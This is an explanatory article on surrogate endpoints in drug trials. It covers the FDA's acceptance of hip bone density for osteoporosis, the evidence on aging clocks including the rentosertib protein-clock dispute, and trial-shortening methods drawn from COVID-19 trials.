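Osteoporosis weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause, until a minor fall can break one. Doctors have routinely measured bone mineral density with a low-dose X-ray scan since the 1980s. Drug trials used density as a surrogate for fractures until results with fluoride reduced confidence in it, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In a pivotal trial, fluoride increased density without reducing fractures. Fluoride changes the mineral in bone, making the bone denser but more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to count fractures to get a drug approved.

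Fractures are rare enough that such trials must be very large. Suppose 1% of untreated women in a trial break a hip each year. To have a good chance of detecting the effect of a drug that prevents 40% of these fractures, investigators would need to record about 160 hip fractures, which means following 5,000 women for four years. Once that drug is on the market, giving a placebo to women at high risk is hard to justify. If the next drug leads to 20% fewer hip fractures than the first, a trial comparing the two would need 844 hip fractures, which would take almost ten years with 16,000 women.

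Actual trials usually count other fractures as well. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Dennis Black, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, called them "so big that people are not developing drugs anymore" in Healio's *Osteoporosis therapies reduce fracture risk for women regardless of BMD status* (2020).

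In 2013 Black, Mary Bouxsein of Harvard and Richard Eastell of Sheffield started a project called SABRE to find out whether density could replace fractures after all. Black, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker*, pooled individual records from 91,779 people in 23 placebo-controlled trials. They compared each drug's effect on density after two years with its effect on fractures. For density at the hip, r² was 0.73 for fractures of the spine, 0.53 for fractures elsewhere and 0.41 for hip fractures. (Cummings and Kritchevsky attach the 0.73 to hip fractures, which makes density look like a better guide to the most dangerous fractures than it is.)

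A common benchmark for a strong surrogate is an r² of 0.65. IFP argues that such benchmarks are only a guide, since diastolic blood pressure, a well-established surrogate for stroke, reaches 0.58. Hip fractures are rare, so each trial measures the effect on them imprecisely, which lowers r² even if the true relationship is strong.

The thresholds are more useful to someone planning a trial. If a drug raises hip density by at least 1.42% more than placebo over two years, it will almost certainly reduce spine fractures. For hip fractures, the threshold is 3.18%. Changes in density explained between 44% and 67% of the reduction in fractures, so density doesn't meet Prentice's standard of capturing the whole effect. It still predicted the direction of the effect well enough to be useful, at least for the kinds of drug in the pooled trials.

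### Twelve years to validate a known marker

On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint. ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that the researchers had by then collected 52 trials with 160,000 patients, from about 15 companies. The FDA's notice (2025) covers only the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, in phase 3 trials of new treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

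Companies had already run the trials, so none of the project's 12 years were spent waiting for bones to break. According to IFP, the researchers spent years finding out who owned each dataset after mergers and licensing deals, then negotiating legal terms with the owners. They had finished pooling and analysing the data by 2018, when they sent the FDA their first formal letter. In March 2024 the agency promised a decision by January 2025, but its decision came 11 months late. The project had about $2 million in total, including a grant from the National Dairy Council, and its three leaders ran it alongside their academic jobs. Black told IFP that more staff to obtain and handle the data would have sped it up. A rule requiring companies to share old trial data could also have saved a lot of this time, but a more intelligent analyst could have saved little.

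The new endpoint makes trials much smaller and somewhat shorter.

| | Trial that counts fractures | Trial that measures hip density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 10,000 to 16,000 | About 500 to 1,200 |
| Follow-up | 3 to 5 years | 2 years |
| Cost | $500 million to $1 billion or more | Possibly under $100 million |

Using bone density shortens follow-up by only one to three years. IFP expects trials of less than 18 months, but the FDA's terms require a measurement at 24 months. Measuring earlier would also make the surrogate less reliable. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) reports an r² for all fractures that caused symptoms of 0.71 when trials measured density after two years and 0.46 after one. Recruiting 500 women instead of 12,000 also saves time, but most of the saving is in money.

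A small trial can miss harms that a large one would find. Merck's drug odanacatib raised bone density and reduced fractures in a program with more than 16,000 women, but Merck abandoned it after 12 years and about $1.6 billion because it increased the risk of stroke. To reliably detect a drug that raises stroke risk by a third, investigators need about 500 strokes, but a group of 500 women would have perhaps five or ten in two years. The FDA has accepted bone density as evidence that a drug works. That does not settle how many people must take the drug, and for how long, before doctors know it is safe.

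### Whether one validation serves every later drug

Bone density can shorten trials today because companies spent decades running long ones. The 23 trials that Black and colleagues pooled in 2020 followed patients for one to nine years. Researchers need the results of a field's first trials to validate a surrogate, so the surrogate can't shorten those trials.

The validation may not carry over to a drug that works in a new way, either. Most of the evidence for bone density comes from drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Vilaca and colleagues tested whether the relationship also holds for other drugs, including those that build new bone. Only two of the 14 placebo-controlled trials that measured density at two years tested these other drugs. For spine fractures, r² was 0.73 with both trials included and 0.78 without them. The similar values are reassuring, but they are weak evidence because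 removing two of 14 trials could hardly have changed the result much. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few trials to analyse the other drugs separately.

Romosozumab, which both builds bone and slows its loss, is better evidence. It raised hip density by about 6% in a year, far more than most drugs do, and its effect on fractures still fell within the range the line predicted. Even so, Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, warns that a drug with a truly new mechanism may need additional evidence. IFP regards fluoride as an exception that today's animal tests would screen out. That is probably true of fluoride, but researchers worked out why it failed only after a fracture trial showed that it did.

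The best answer to the circularity is that any company can use a surrogate once researchers have validated it. If each new osteoporosis trial costs $400 million less, the first one saves 200 times SABRE's $2 million budget, and several companies can run such trials at once. Some drugs may get trials they would otherwise never have had. The head of Entera Bio, a small company developing an osteoporosis pill, told IFP that a fracture trial would be too expensive for it. In July 2025, before the formal decision, the FDA let the company use bone density in its phase 3 trial.

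Evidence from cancer suggests that accepting surrogates could greatly increase investment. According to Teslo, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts surrogates, attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours. They attributed the gap to shorter trials, which leave a company more years of patent protection. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

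The first round of aging trials hasn't happened yet, so nobody can check whether the drugs that improve a marker most also add the most years. Cummings and Kritchevsky conclude that aging trials should agree on common outcomes, share their data and store blood and tissue. If someone invents a better marker in 2040, researchers could measure it in stored blood from finished trials instead of waiting for another generation of patients. Trials of drugs that fail would also help, because a marker that improves while patients do no better is a bad surrogate. TAME could have supplied one of the first data points for this comparison, whatever its result.

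### Cancer drugs approved before the proof

The FDA sometimes approves a drug based on a surrogate that hasn't been validated. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a marker "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in further trials. For cancer drugs, the marker is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

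A 2024 *JAMA* study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff covered 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, which left more than five years to confirm a benefit. Only 20 (43%) had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such proof. Companies had withdrawn another ten, and seven were still undecided.

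Some of the unconfirmed drugs may well work. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes a survival difference harder to detect. But more than five years is a long time in advanced cancer, where patients often die within a year or two. Patients got earlier access to many of these drugs without learning whether the drugs would help them.

A patient with no other treatment may reasonably accept that. The trade-off is worse for a healthy 62-year-old who is offered an anti-aging drug on the evidence that it improves an unvalidated marker, such as an aging clock. Few people that age die each year, so a confirmatory trial the size of a typical cancer trial would take decades to record enough deaths.

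## Aging clocks as trial endpoints

An aging clock is a statistical model that estimates biological age, or the pace of aging, from molecules in a sample, usually of blood. Trial designers like the idea because a clock might replace years of counting deaths. A drug that made 70-year-olds biologically three years younger would cut their death rate by about 23%. To detect that, a trial of 10,000 people would need about 617 deaths, which would take three and a half years. If a clock measured the change correctly, a trial of about 60 people could detect it as soon as it happened. (This assumes that readings among people of the same age have a standard deviation of five years, and that a person's readings before and after treatment have a correlation of 0.7.)

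Many treatments lower clock readings. Nobody has yet shown that the treatments that lower them most also prevent the most deaths.

### How researchers build a clock

Most clocks use DNA methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that helps control which genes are active. A laboratory chip measures the fraction of DNA copies that carry a tag at each of hundreds of thousands of sites. As people age, this fraction rises at some sites and falls at others. Protein clocks use protein levels in the blood instead.

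Researchers first choose a target, the quantity that the clock should predict. They then look for a weighted sum of the measurements that comes close to the target in people for whom they know both. Because there are far more sites than people, ordinary regression could match everyone in the data exactly by fitting noise, and would then fail on anyone new. Penalized regression avoids this by adding a cost for large weights. The usual form, called the elastic net, chooses the weights β that minimise

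Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ[α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + (1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ²]

where yᵢ is the target for person i and xᵢⱼ is that person's measurement at site j. The first term is the prediction error. In the penalty, the absolute values push most weights to exactly zero, and the squares spread weight among sites that change together. The number α sets the balance between the two, and λ sets the size of the whole penalty. Researchers choose λ by fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest, and then test the finished clock on people from other studies. Steve Horvath's clock of 2013 kept 353 sites and typically came within four years of a person's true age.

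The meaning of a lower reading depends on the target.

| Generation | Target | Example | What a lower reading means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Calendar age | Horvath's clock | The sample resembles a younger person's |
| Second | Risk of death | GrimAge | The sample resembles those of people who lived longer |
| Third | Measured pace of decline | DunedinPACE | The sample resembles those of people who declined more slowly |

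A first-generation clock that predicted age perfectly would be useless in a trial because it would only return the participant's calendar age. When a clock estimates from a blood sample that a 60-year-old is 65, researchers hope the difference means the person is aging badly, but it may be the model's error.

The newer aging clocks rely on data that took many years to collect. Researchers built DunedinPACE from measurements of organ function in about 1,000 New Zealanders, taken four times between the ages of 26 and 45. GrimAge uses data from people whom researchers had followed for years to see who died. Later trials can use these clocks without repeating the years of follow-up.

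Clocks predict health in people whose data weren't used to build them. Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases*, showed this for a protein clock in several populations. *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases* found that Europeans whose protein age was high were more likely to die and to develop heart disease, dementia and several cancers. But adding the clock to other risk factors improved the prediction of death only slightly.

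### Noise and disagreement between clocks

Two epigenetic clock tests of the same person can differ by 0.9 to 2.4 years, according to *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). Newer clocks that pool many DNA sites reduce the typical difference to between 0.3 and 0.8 years. These errors largely average out in a trial with hundreds of participants, but they matter much more to someone who buys one test before taking a supplement and another afterwards.

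The number of clocks is a bigger problem. If researchers test a useless treatment with 12 independent clocks, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level for each, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one significant fall in biological age. Real clocks overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower, but anyone who reports only the best result will often report a false one.

Borrus and colleagues took three studies of diet, exercise or vitamins in which one clock's age estimate had fallen significantly, and calculated 11 more clocks for each. None of the additional estimates fell significantly. The studies had only 14 to 30 participants, so the other clocks could have missed a real effect, but the original findings now look doubtful.

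The researchers then examined major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19, which should make people biologically older. Clocks trained on mortality or pace of aging rose significantly in 16 of 18 tests, while clocks trained on calendar age did so in only 3 of 18. The researchers therefore trust a result more if the low-noise clocks change, if the mortality and pace clocks change, and if several clocks move in the same direction.

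The surgery result also shows a weakness in aging clocks, which evidently respond to passing stress and illness as well as to permanent damage. The patients' readings rose within about a day, too quickly to reflect years of lasting damage, and earlier research found that such rises are reversible. A drug could therefore lower a reading just by relieving an illness.

*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) calculated 16 clocks for 51 studies of treatments meant to promote longevity. Nineteen treatments lowered the readings overall, five raised them, and the rest had no clear effect. DunedinPACE responded most often, falling significantly in 16 studies and rising in one. Drugs had the largest average effect, at only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

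Anti-TNF drugs, which treat arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease by blocking an inflammatory signal, gave some of the most consistent results, lowering nearly all the newer clocks by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that these drugs might prevent harmful aging in such patients, but reduced inflammation would explain the result equally well. Five studies of senolytics gave contradictory results, with some clocks rising and others falling.

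Sehgal and colleagues compared people's clock readings before and after treatment without a placebo group, although untreated groups showed no similar fall in readings. They also judged clocks partly by how much their readings fell across all the treatments, assuming that the treatments worked. A clock would therefore score better if its readings fell after a useless treatment. Some of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, a company that sells clock tests.

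### Calorie restriction, omega-3 and semaglutide

Trials are more informative when they include a placebo or control group. In the CALERIE trial, researchers randomly assigned 220 healthy, non-obese adults either to cut their calories by 25% for two years or to eat as usual. People on the diet cut their calories by about 12%. Reda Waziry and colleagues analysed blood from 197 participants and reported in *Nature Aging* in 2023 that the diet lowered DunedinPACE by 2% to 3%. The diet did not significantly change PhenoAge or GrimAge, two clocks trained on the risk of death.

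The disagreement among the three clocks may be harmless here, although a change in only one is usually a warning sign. A pace clock should respond as soon as the pace of aging changes, but an age clock can respond only after the difference has built up. Someone who ages 2.5% more slowly for two years ends up only 18 days biologically younger than they would have been, which is far too little for an age clock to detect.

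Columbia University's announcement of the result linked the slower pace of aging to a 10% to 15% lower risk of death, similar to the effect of a quit-smoking program. This figure comes from comparing people whose pace of aging differs for many reasons, so it doesn't show that people who slow their aging by dieting get the same benefit.

In DO-HEALTH, people aged 70 or older took omega-3, vitamin D, both or neither for three years, with or without an exercise program. Heike Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues reported clock results for 777 Swiss participants in *Nature Aging* in 2025. Omega-3 lowered three of the four clocks (PhenoAge, DunedinPACE and a newer version of GrimAge, but not the original). The effects were equivalent to about three to four months of aging over the three years. In the full trial of 2,157 people, no treatment significantly improved any of the main outcomes, which covered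 blood pressure, physical performance, cognition, fractures and infections. The clocks may have detected a benefit too small to show up in these outcomes, or a change in the blood that doesn't improve health.

Semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug for diabetes and weight loss, had much larger effects. In a 2025 preprint, Michael Corley and colleagues analysed blood from 84 adults with HIV and excess abdominal fat who had taken semaglutide or a placebo for 32 weeks. Semaglutide lowered the original GrimAge by 1.4 years, a low-noise version of it by 3.1 years and PhenoAge by 4.9 years, and slowed DunedinPACE by about 9%. A clock meant to estimate intrinsic capacity did not change.

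This is stronger evidence than most clock studies provide, because several mortality and pace clocks moved together against a placebo. But the researchers planned the analysis after the trial, and these patients have unusual fat and chronic inflammation, both of which semaglutide reduces. That alone could make their blood look younger, and healthy people might see a smaller change. Sehgal and colleagues include semaglutide in their 2026 comparison, but they average it with other drugs, such as anti-TNF therapy, so the average can't be used to rule this out.

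### Six protein clocks in patients on rentosertib

The same question arises with rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine designed using AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. In a phase 2a trial in China, 71 patients took one of three regimens or a placebo for 12 weeks. In September 2026, *Nature Biotechnology* published an analysis of blood from 42 of them. Researchers measured 2,841 proteins at the start and after two, four and 12 weeks, then used six protein clocks to estimate the patients' biological age.

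The largest effect came at week four in patients taking 30 mg twice a day. The clocks trained on calendar age put them 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. Insilico Medicine's announcement, *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026), says the six clocks "unanimously indicated" a reversal. Readings fell on all six, but Hindustan Times' *The evolving science around longevity, and its unknowns* points out that the two trained on the risk of illness and death showed no real change.

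A drug that stopped aging completely would lower the reading by only four weeks compared with placebo over a four-week trial, so slower aging can't explain a fall of three years. Either rentosertib reversed several years of aging within a month, or something else changed the proteins.

The most likely explanation is that the drug treated the disease. Pulmonary fibrosis causes inflammation and alters many blood proteins, including some that clocks use to estimate age. A patient whose lungs improve could therefore appear younger even if the rest of the body aged as before.

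In the peer review file for *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (Zhavoronkov, 2026), one referee noted that one of the six clocks, built with fibrosis in mind, may rely on proteins that are themselves markers of the disease. Another wrote that the findings were "entirely consistent with pure disease modification".

Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, and his colleagues gave three main arguments against this explanation:

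- **Lung function.** Improvements in lung capacity were only weakly correlated with falls in the clocks. The regimen that helped the lungs most, 60 mg once a day, was not the one that lowered the clocks most consistently. The referee replied that lung capacity is an incomplete measure of the disease, because a patient's inflammation could subside while capacity stayed the same.
- **Overlap.** The drug changed more of the proteins that clocks use than of the known markers of fibrosis. The referee called this argument circular, since many proteins that differ between old and young people also differ between sick and healthy people of the same age. The researchers agreed and removed it.
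- **Direction.** In patients taking 30 mg twice a day, protein levels tended to move in the opposite direction to normal aging in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The correlation was weak, and recovery from a disease that makes blood look older could also produce it.

Zhavoronkov and colleagues eventually accepted that their data could not settle the question, and they removed the claim that rentosertib slows aging in people.

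Chance is a less likely explanation. Six clocks, three regimens and three dates gave 54 comparisons, of which 21 were significant. When the researchers randomly shuffled patients between groups, an average of only 0.15 comparisons were significant. With an average that low, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred could have produced 21.

But shuffling can't correct for how patients were selected. The analysis could include only those who completed the trial, and The Next Web reports that seven had stopped treatment because of liver toxicity. Removing the six remaining patients with serious adverse events didn't change the pattern, but this doesn't show how the patients who left would have responded.

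The agreement between clocks is also weaker support than it looks. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt found it convincing, saying that the models share neither features nor training data. The referee objected that the clocks use many of the same proteins. Even independent clocks would agree if treating the disease had changed the blood they all measure.

The effect had partly faded by week 12, while patients were still taking the drug. Zhavoronkov and colleagues reply that most of the protein changes lasted, and that the clocks may handle drug-induced changes poorly. If the clocks do handle them poorly, the week 4 readings are doubtful too.

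The results from the two risk-trained clocks fit neither explanation well, because either rejuvenation or a large improvement in a deadly lung disease should have lowered a patient's risk of death. The groups had only 9 to 11 patients each, so those clocks may have missed a real change. If their results were correct, the patients' blood came to look younger but their risk of death did not fall.

Researchers could run a better test fairly quickly by measuring the same proteins in patients taking nintedanib, an older drug for the disease that nobody sells as an aging treatment. If the clock readings fell just as much, the effect would probably come from treating the lungs. Zhavoronkov and colleagues looked for suitable existing data but found none. They also acknowledge that a claim about aging needs a study in people without the disease. In an October 2026 commentary, Neil Robertson and Tamir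 Chandra of the Mayo Clinic discussed what the method can and can't show. According to Inc. Russia's report on the commentary, researchers still need to compare clock readings with long-term records of health and survival.

### Whether a lower reading means a longer life

Aging clocks need the same kind of comparison across trials as bone density, but with disease or death as the outcome instead of fractures. Two treatments already make a very rough comparison possible.

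If three to four months of clock time equaled three to four months of real aging, omega-3 would have a hazard ratio for death of 0.97 or 0.98. In VITAL, a trial of 25,871 people who took omega-3 or a placebo for about five years, the ratio was 1.02, with a plausible range of 0.90 to 1.15. That range includes the clocks' prediction, no effect, and some harm. A trial would need at least 55,000 deaths to detect an effect as small as the clocks predict, so omega-3 is a poor treatment for validating a clock.

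For semaglutide, the same conversion gives a predicted hazard ratio for death of 0.65 with PhenoAge, 0.76 with the low-noise GrimAge and 0.89 with the original GrimAge. The actual ratio was 0.81 in SELECT, a trial of 17,604 people with heart disease and excess weight. This match is encouraging, but the predicted range is so wide that the results of most useful drugs would fall within it. The clock data also came from a different population, people with HIV.

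Researchers could make a fuller comparison in mice within two or three years, because they can take a clock reading and then wait for the animals to die. Early results are mixed. *Proteomic clocks reveal organ-specific signatures of aging in mice* applied protein clocks to mice given treatments such as rapamycin, which reliably lengthens their lives, and found variable responses.

The FDA still accepts no aging clock as a surrogate endpoint. Insilico says its study aligns with the FDA's "BEST" guidelines, but BEST is a glossary of biomarker terms that the agency wrote with the NIH, and using those terms correctly doesn't amount to approval. Companies can use clocks as an additional outcome, as Insilico did.

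The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium, an international group of researchers, wants clocks validated. Its framework, *Biomarkers of Aging for the Identification and Evaluation of Longevity Interventions* (Moqri, Herzog and colleagues, 2023), identifies the lack of agreed standards as an obstacle and proposes common terms and steps for validation. Zhavoronkov co-wrote it, as did Albert Higgins-Chen of Yale, who also worked on both of the 2026 methylation studies. Sehgal and colleagues, including Higgins-Chen, build clocks themselves but still describe surrogate endpoints as an eventual aim.

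### Stored blood from finished trials

Researchers could supply part of the missing evidence without starting new trials. Many large trials have already recorded deaths, and some stored participants' blood, which researchers could now test to measure how much each treatment changed an aging clock's reading.

Researchers wouldn't need blood from everyone in a trial. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so one sample per person taken during treatment is enough. With samples from 500 treated people and 500 controls, they could estimate the treatment's average effect on clock age to within about seven months. At a few hundred dollars a sample, this would cost a few hundred thousand dollars per trial. Samples taken only before treatment couldn't show its effect.

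The best trials for testing an aging clock are ones in which a treatment clearly changed the death rate. In SPRINT, a trial of 9,361 people, intensive treatment of high blood pressure reduced deaths by 27%, equivalent to the effect of being 3.6 years younger. Torcetrapib raised the death rate by 58%, equivalent to the effect of being more than five years older. If Pfizer kept suitable blood from the torcetrapib trial, it would be excellent for testing clocks, because a clock whose reading fell or stayed the same in those patients would have failed to detect a lethal drug.

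A clock may miss some dangers even if it passes this test. The drugs in CAST killed people by disturbing the heart's rhythm, and blood taken beforehand may show no sign of that risk. A good clock result therefore couldn't replace safety follow-up.

The laboratory work on stored blood could take months, but getting the samples could take years, just as it took years to get the old trial data for bone density. Researchers also need consent that covers the new tests, and samples, unlike data, can be used up. Protein levels can change in storage, so old samples may be less reliable for protein clocks.

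Finished trials mostly tested familiar drugs, such as those for cholesterol, blood pressure and diabetes. A clock that worked for all of them could still fail for a therapy that alters the blood or the methylation tags directly. After a bone marrow transplant, for example, a clock's estimate from the patient's blood is close to the donor's age. An old person with young blood-forming cells could appear decades younger even though their heart and brain had not changed.

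Partial reprogramming raises a similar problem because it resets the DNA tags that methylation clocks measure. The cells might become healthier as their tags changed, or the tags might change while waste, mutations and scar tissue remained. No one has completed a survival trial of partial reprogramming, so researchers have no stored samples from one that they could use to find out. The first such trial would have to count illnesses or deaths.

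## The COVID-19 trials and what faster designs can remove

A trial that counts illnesses can be quick. In 2020 Moderna took a COVID-19 vaccine from a published virus sequence to emergency authorization in the United States in less than a year, and its main trial counted cases of disease rather than a surrogate such as antibodies. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, usually cited as the previous record, took about four years. Some of the methods that made Moderna's vaccine so fast would work just as well for an aging drug, but others depended on the virus.

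### Moderna's vaccine in 2020

Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus on 10 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a design, a strand of messenger RNA that makes cells produce the virus's spike protein. The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March. Phase 3 began on 27 July, Moderna applied to the FDA on 30 November, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on 18 December.

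| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 10 to 13 January | 3 | 1% |
| Making the first doses and preparing phase 1 | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | 18% |
| Human trials | 16 March to 30 November | 259 | 76% |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5% |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved three days. The design took only three days because researchers had already spent years learning how to hold the spike protein of a related virus in the right shape.

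Lindsey Baden and colleagues reported the phase 3 result in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial had 30,420 participants, half on the vaccine and half on a placebo. In the main analysis, 11 people on the vaccine and 185 on placebo had fallen ill with COVID-19, a hazard ratio of about 0.06. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial could detect an effect that large after about five cases, though the formula is unreliable for so few. The investigators had planned for 151 cases because they couldn't assume the vaccine would work so well.

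Infection was fairly common. At the placebo group's rate, about 5.7% of people would have fallen ill in a year, less than three times the yearly death rate of 70-year-olds. The number of participants and how well the vaccine worked mattered at least as much to the trial's speed.

Protection also began within weeks. The investigators counted cases from two weeks after the second injection, or six weeks after the first. Those six weeks were a third of the time between the start of phase 3 and the application. If the vaccine had taken two years to work, the trial could not have shown a benefit before July 2022, however many people caught the virus.

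Moderna saved more time by overlapping the phases. Phase 2 began in May, while phase 1 was still running, and phase 3 began less than two weeks after a journal published the preliminary phase 1 report. The US government ordered 100 million doses in August for about $1.5 billion, so factories were producing the vaccine before anyone knew that it worked. The money would have been lost if the vaccine had failed. Early production removed most of the wait between authorization and the first public vaccinations, though it did not shorten the trial.

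The FDA would not authorize a COVID-19 vaccine until researchers had followed at least half of the trial participants for two months after their last dose. That was reasonable for a vaccine, since most known vaccine harms appear within weeks, but it would be very short for a pill that people take for decades.

Once the vaccine was authorized, Moderna offered it to the placebo group, and most accepted, so the trial could no longer compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people over several years. An aging trial that succeeded early would face the same pressure to offer its treatment to the control group, and would lose the comparison it needed to find out how long the benefit lasts.

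### RECOVERY

The British trial RECOVERY used death as its endpoint and was faster still. It tested several existing drugs in people hospitalised with COVID-19 and enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the investigators drafted the protocol. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

Of 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of 4,321 patients on usual care. After adjustment for age, the drug cut the death rate by about 17%. It helped patients on ventilators most: 29.3% died with the drug, compared with 41.4% without it. Among patients who needed no oxygen, the death rate was higher with the drug (17.8% against 14.0%), though that difference could be due to chance.

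Dexamethasone's effect was modest, about the size one might hope for from a first aging drug. RECOVERY detected it in under three months because a quarter of the patients died within four weeks. The dexamethasone comparison included 1,592 deaths. A trial of 10,000 people around 70 would need almost nine years to record that many.

RECOVERY was a platform trial, in which several treatments share one protocol and one control group, and investigators can add or drop treatments as results come in. Within about 100 days it had also shown that hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug combination lopinavir-ritonavir didn't reduce deaths. Hospitals filled in short forms, and the investigators took much of the remaining data from national health records. An aging trial could use all of these methods, but its participants would die at a lower rate than patients hospitalized with COVID-19, so a trial of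 the same size would take longer to record as many deaths.

### Four ways to shorten a trial

Platform trials are one kind of adaptive design, in which a trial's size, arms or allocation may change partway through by rules fixed in advance. The oldest and best-tested kind is group-sequential stopping, in which an independent board reviews the results at planned points and can recommend ending the trial if the drug is clearly working, clearly harmful or very unlikely to succeed. The board can't apply the usual 5% test at each review, because every review adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced reviews of a useless drug, that test would give at least one "significant" result about 14% of the time. Investigators therefore set a much stricter threshold for early reviews.

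The trial of 10,000 people that needs 844 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8 could add one interim analysis halfway, at 422 deaths. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, which is commonly used, requires a difference of 2.80 standard errors at halfway and 1.98 at the end, instead of 1.96 for a single test.

Suppose that after 2.4 years 241 people have died in the control group and 181 in the treated group. If the drug did nothing, each death would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the difference would have a standard error of √422, or 20.5. The actual difference is 60, or 2.9 standard errors, so the board stops the trial and saves another 2.4 years. With this extra look at the data, the trial would need only about six more deaths in total to keep its power.

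A drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.8 would stop this trial early only about 31% of the time, and a drug with a ratio of 0.7 about 81% of the time. Stopping early also exaggerates the drug's benefit. The trial stops at halfway only if the estimated ratio is 0.76 or lower, so a drug whose true ratio is 0.8 can stop it only if chance makes the drug look better than it is. The estimate would then average about 0.72, and the drug would seem to make people 3.8 years younger when it really made them 2.6 years younger.

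Moderna planned interim analyses of its trial at 53 and 106 cases. The virus was spreading so fast that the first analysis, in November, already included 95.

A seamless phase 2/3 trial removes the gap between phases. Investigators start with several doses, pick one at a planned point, and continue with more participants under the same protocol. The people already on the chosen dose stay in the trial and count towards the final result. Pfizer and BioNTech combined their phases in this way for their COVID-19 vaccine. A company that uses this design gives up the pause in which it might have noticed a problem, and it has to choose the dose on early data. The dose that looks best early on will usually seem better than it is, so the final analysis has to correct for how the dose was chosen.

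Platform trials that share a control group need fewer participants as well as less time. Testing four drugs in separate trials, with 5,000 people in each group, takes 40,000 participants. With one shared control group, it takes 25,000. If the control group is twice as large as each drug group, as RECOVERY's roughly was, 22,500 participants give the same precision. Each new drug can also be tested at hospitals that are already recruiting. But if the control group happens to do badly, all four drugs will look better than they are. Care can also improve over the years, so a drug added late should be compared with controls who joined at the same time.

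Response-adaptive allocation changes the odds of assignment during the trial, so that more of the later participants receive whichever treatment is doing best. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, uses it to test many drugs quickly, with an outcome that doctors can read at surgery about six months later. In a trial of one drug against placebo, it can slow the trial down, because a four-to-one split needs 56% more deaths than an even one to detect the same effect.

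Changing the odds of treatment during a trial can produce results that doctors don't trust. In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues tested a heart-lung machine in newborns with failing lungs, and each success raised the odds that the next baby would get the machine. All eleven babies who got it lived, and the one baby who got ordinary care died. Many doctors would not rely on a control group of one, and the machine's value remained in dispute until the results of a conventional British trial of 185 babies came out in 1996.

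### An aging trial with a two-year lag

If an aging drug had no effect on the death rate for two years and then cut it by a fifth, a conventional trial of 10,000 people would take 8.3 years. None of the four methods removes the two-year delay, and two of them work much worse than usual.

Group-sequential stopping loses most of its value when the drug's effect is delayed. By about four years, half of the 1,540 deaths the trial needs would have occurred, but 400 of those 770 would have come before the drug started working. The chance of stopping at an interim analysis at that point falls from 31% to about 10%. With 100,000 people, half the needed deaths would occur before the drug had any effect.

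Stopping a trial early for failure is risky when the drug takes two years to start reducing deaths. At the two-year mark the treated and control groups should have about the same number of deaths, so a board that ended the trial whenever the treated group didn't have fewer would reject a working drug half the time. Investigators could avoid this by counting only deaths after the second year. They could then check the results after 4.3 years with 10,000 people, or after 2.2 years with 100,000. But they would need to know the lag in advance, and nobody will know it for the first successful aging drug.

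A seamless design has an advantage here that it lacks in most fields, because participants who continue from phase 2 into phase 3 are already partway through the two-year lag. If phase 3 instead started with new people six months after a one-year phase 2, they would begin the lag from zero. But the investigators would have to choose the dose using a marker such as an aging clock, since deaths in the first year would not yet reflect the drug's effect. If they chose the wrong dose, they would have to wait through another lag.

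Platform trials, which test several drugs within one trial, keep their full advantage. Four such trials run one after another would take 33 years, while one platform of 25,000 people would answer all four questions in 8.3 years. No other method saves as much time, because a platform reduces the number of experiments that have to run in sequence. It can't help when the choice of the next drug depends on the result for the last one.

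Response-adaptive allocation would save nothing. If recruitment took two years, every participant would already be in a group before the first informative death.

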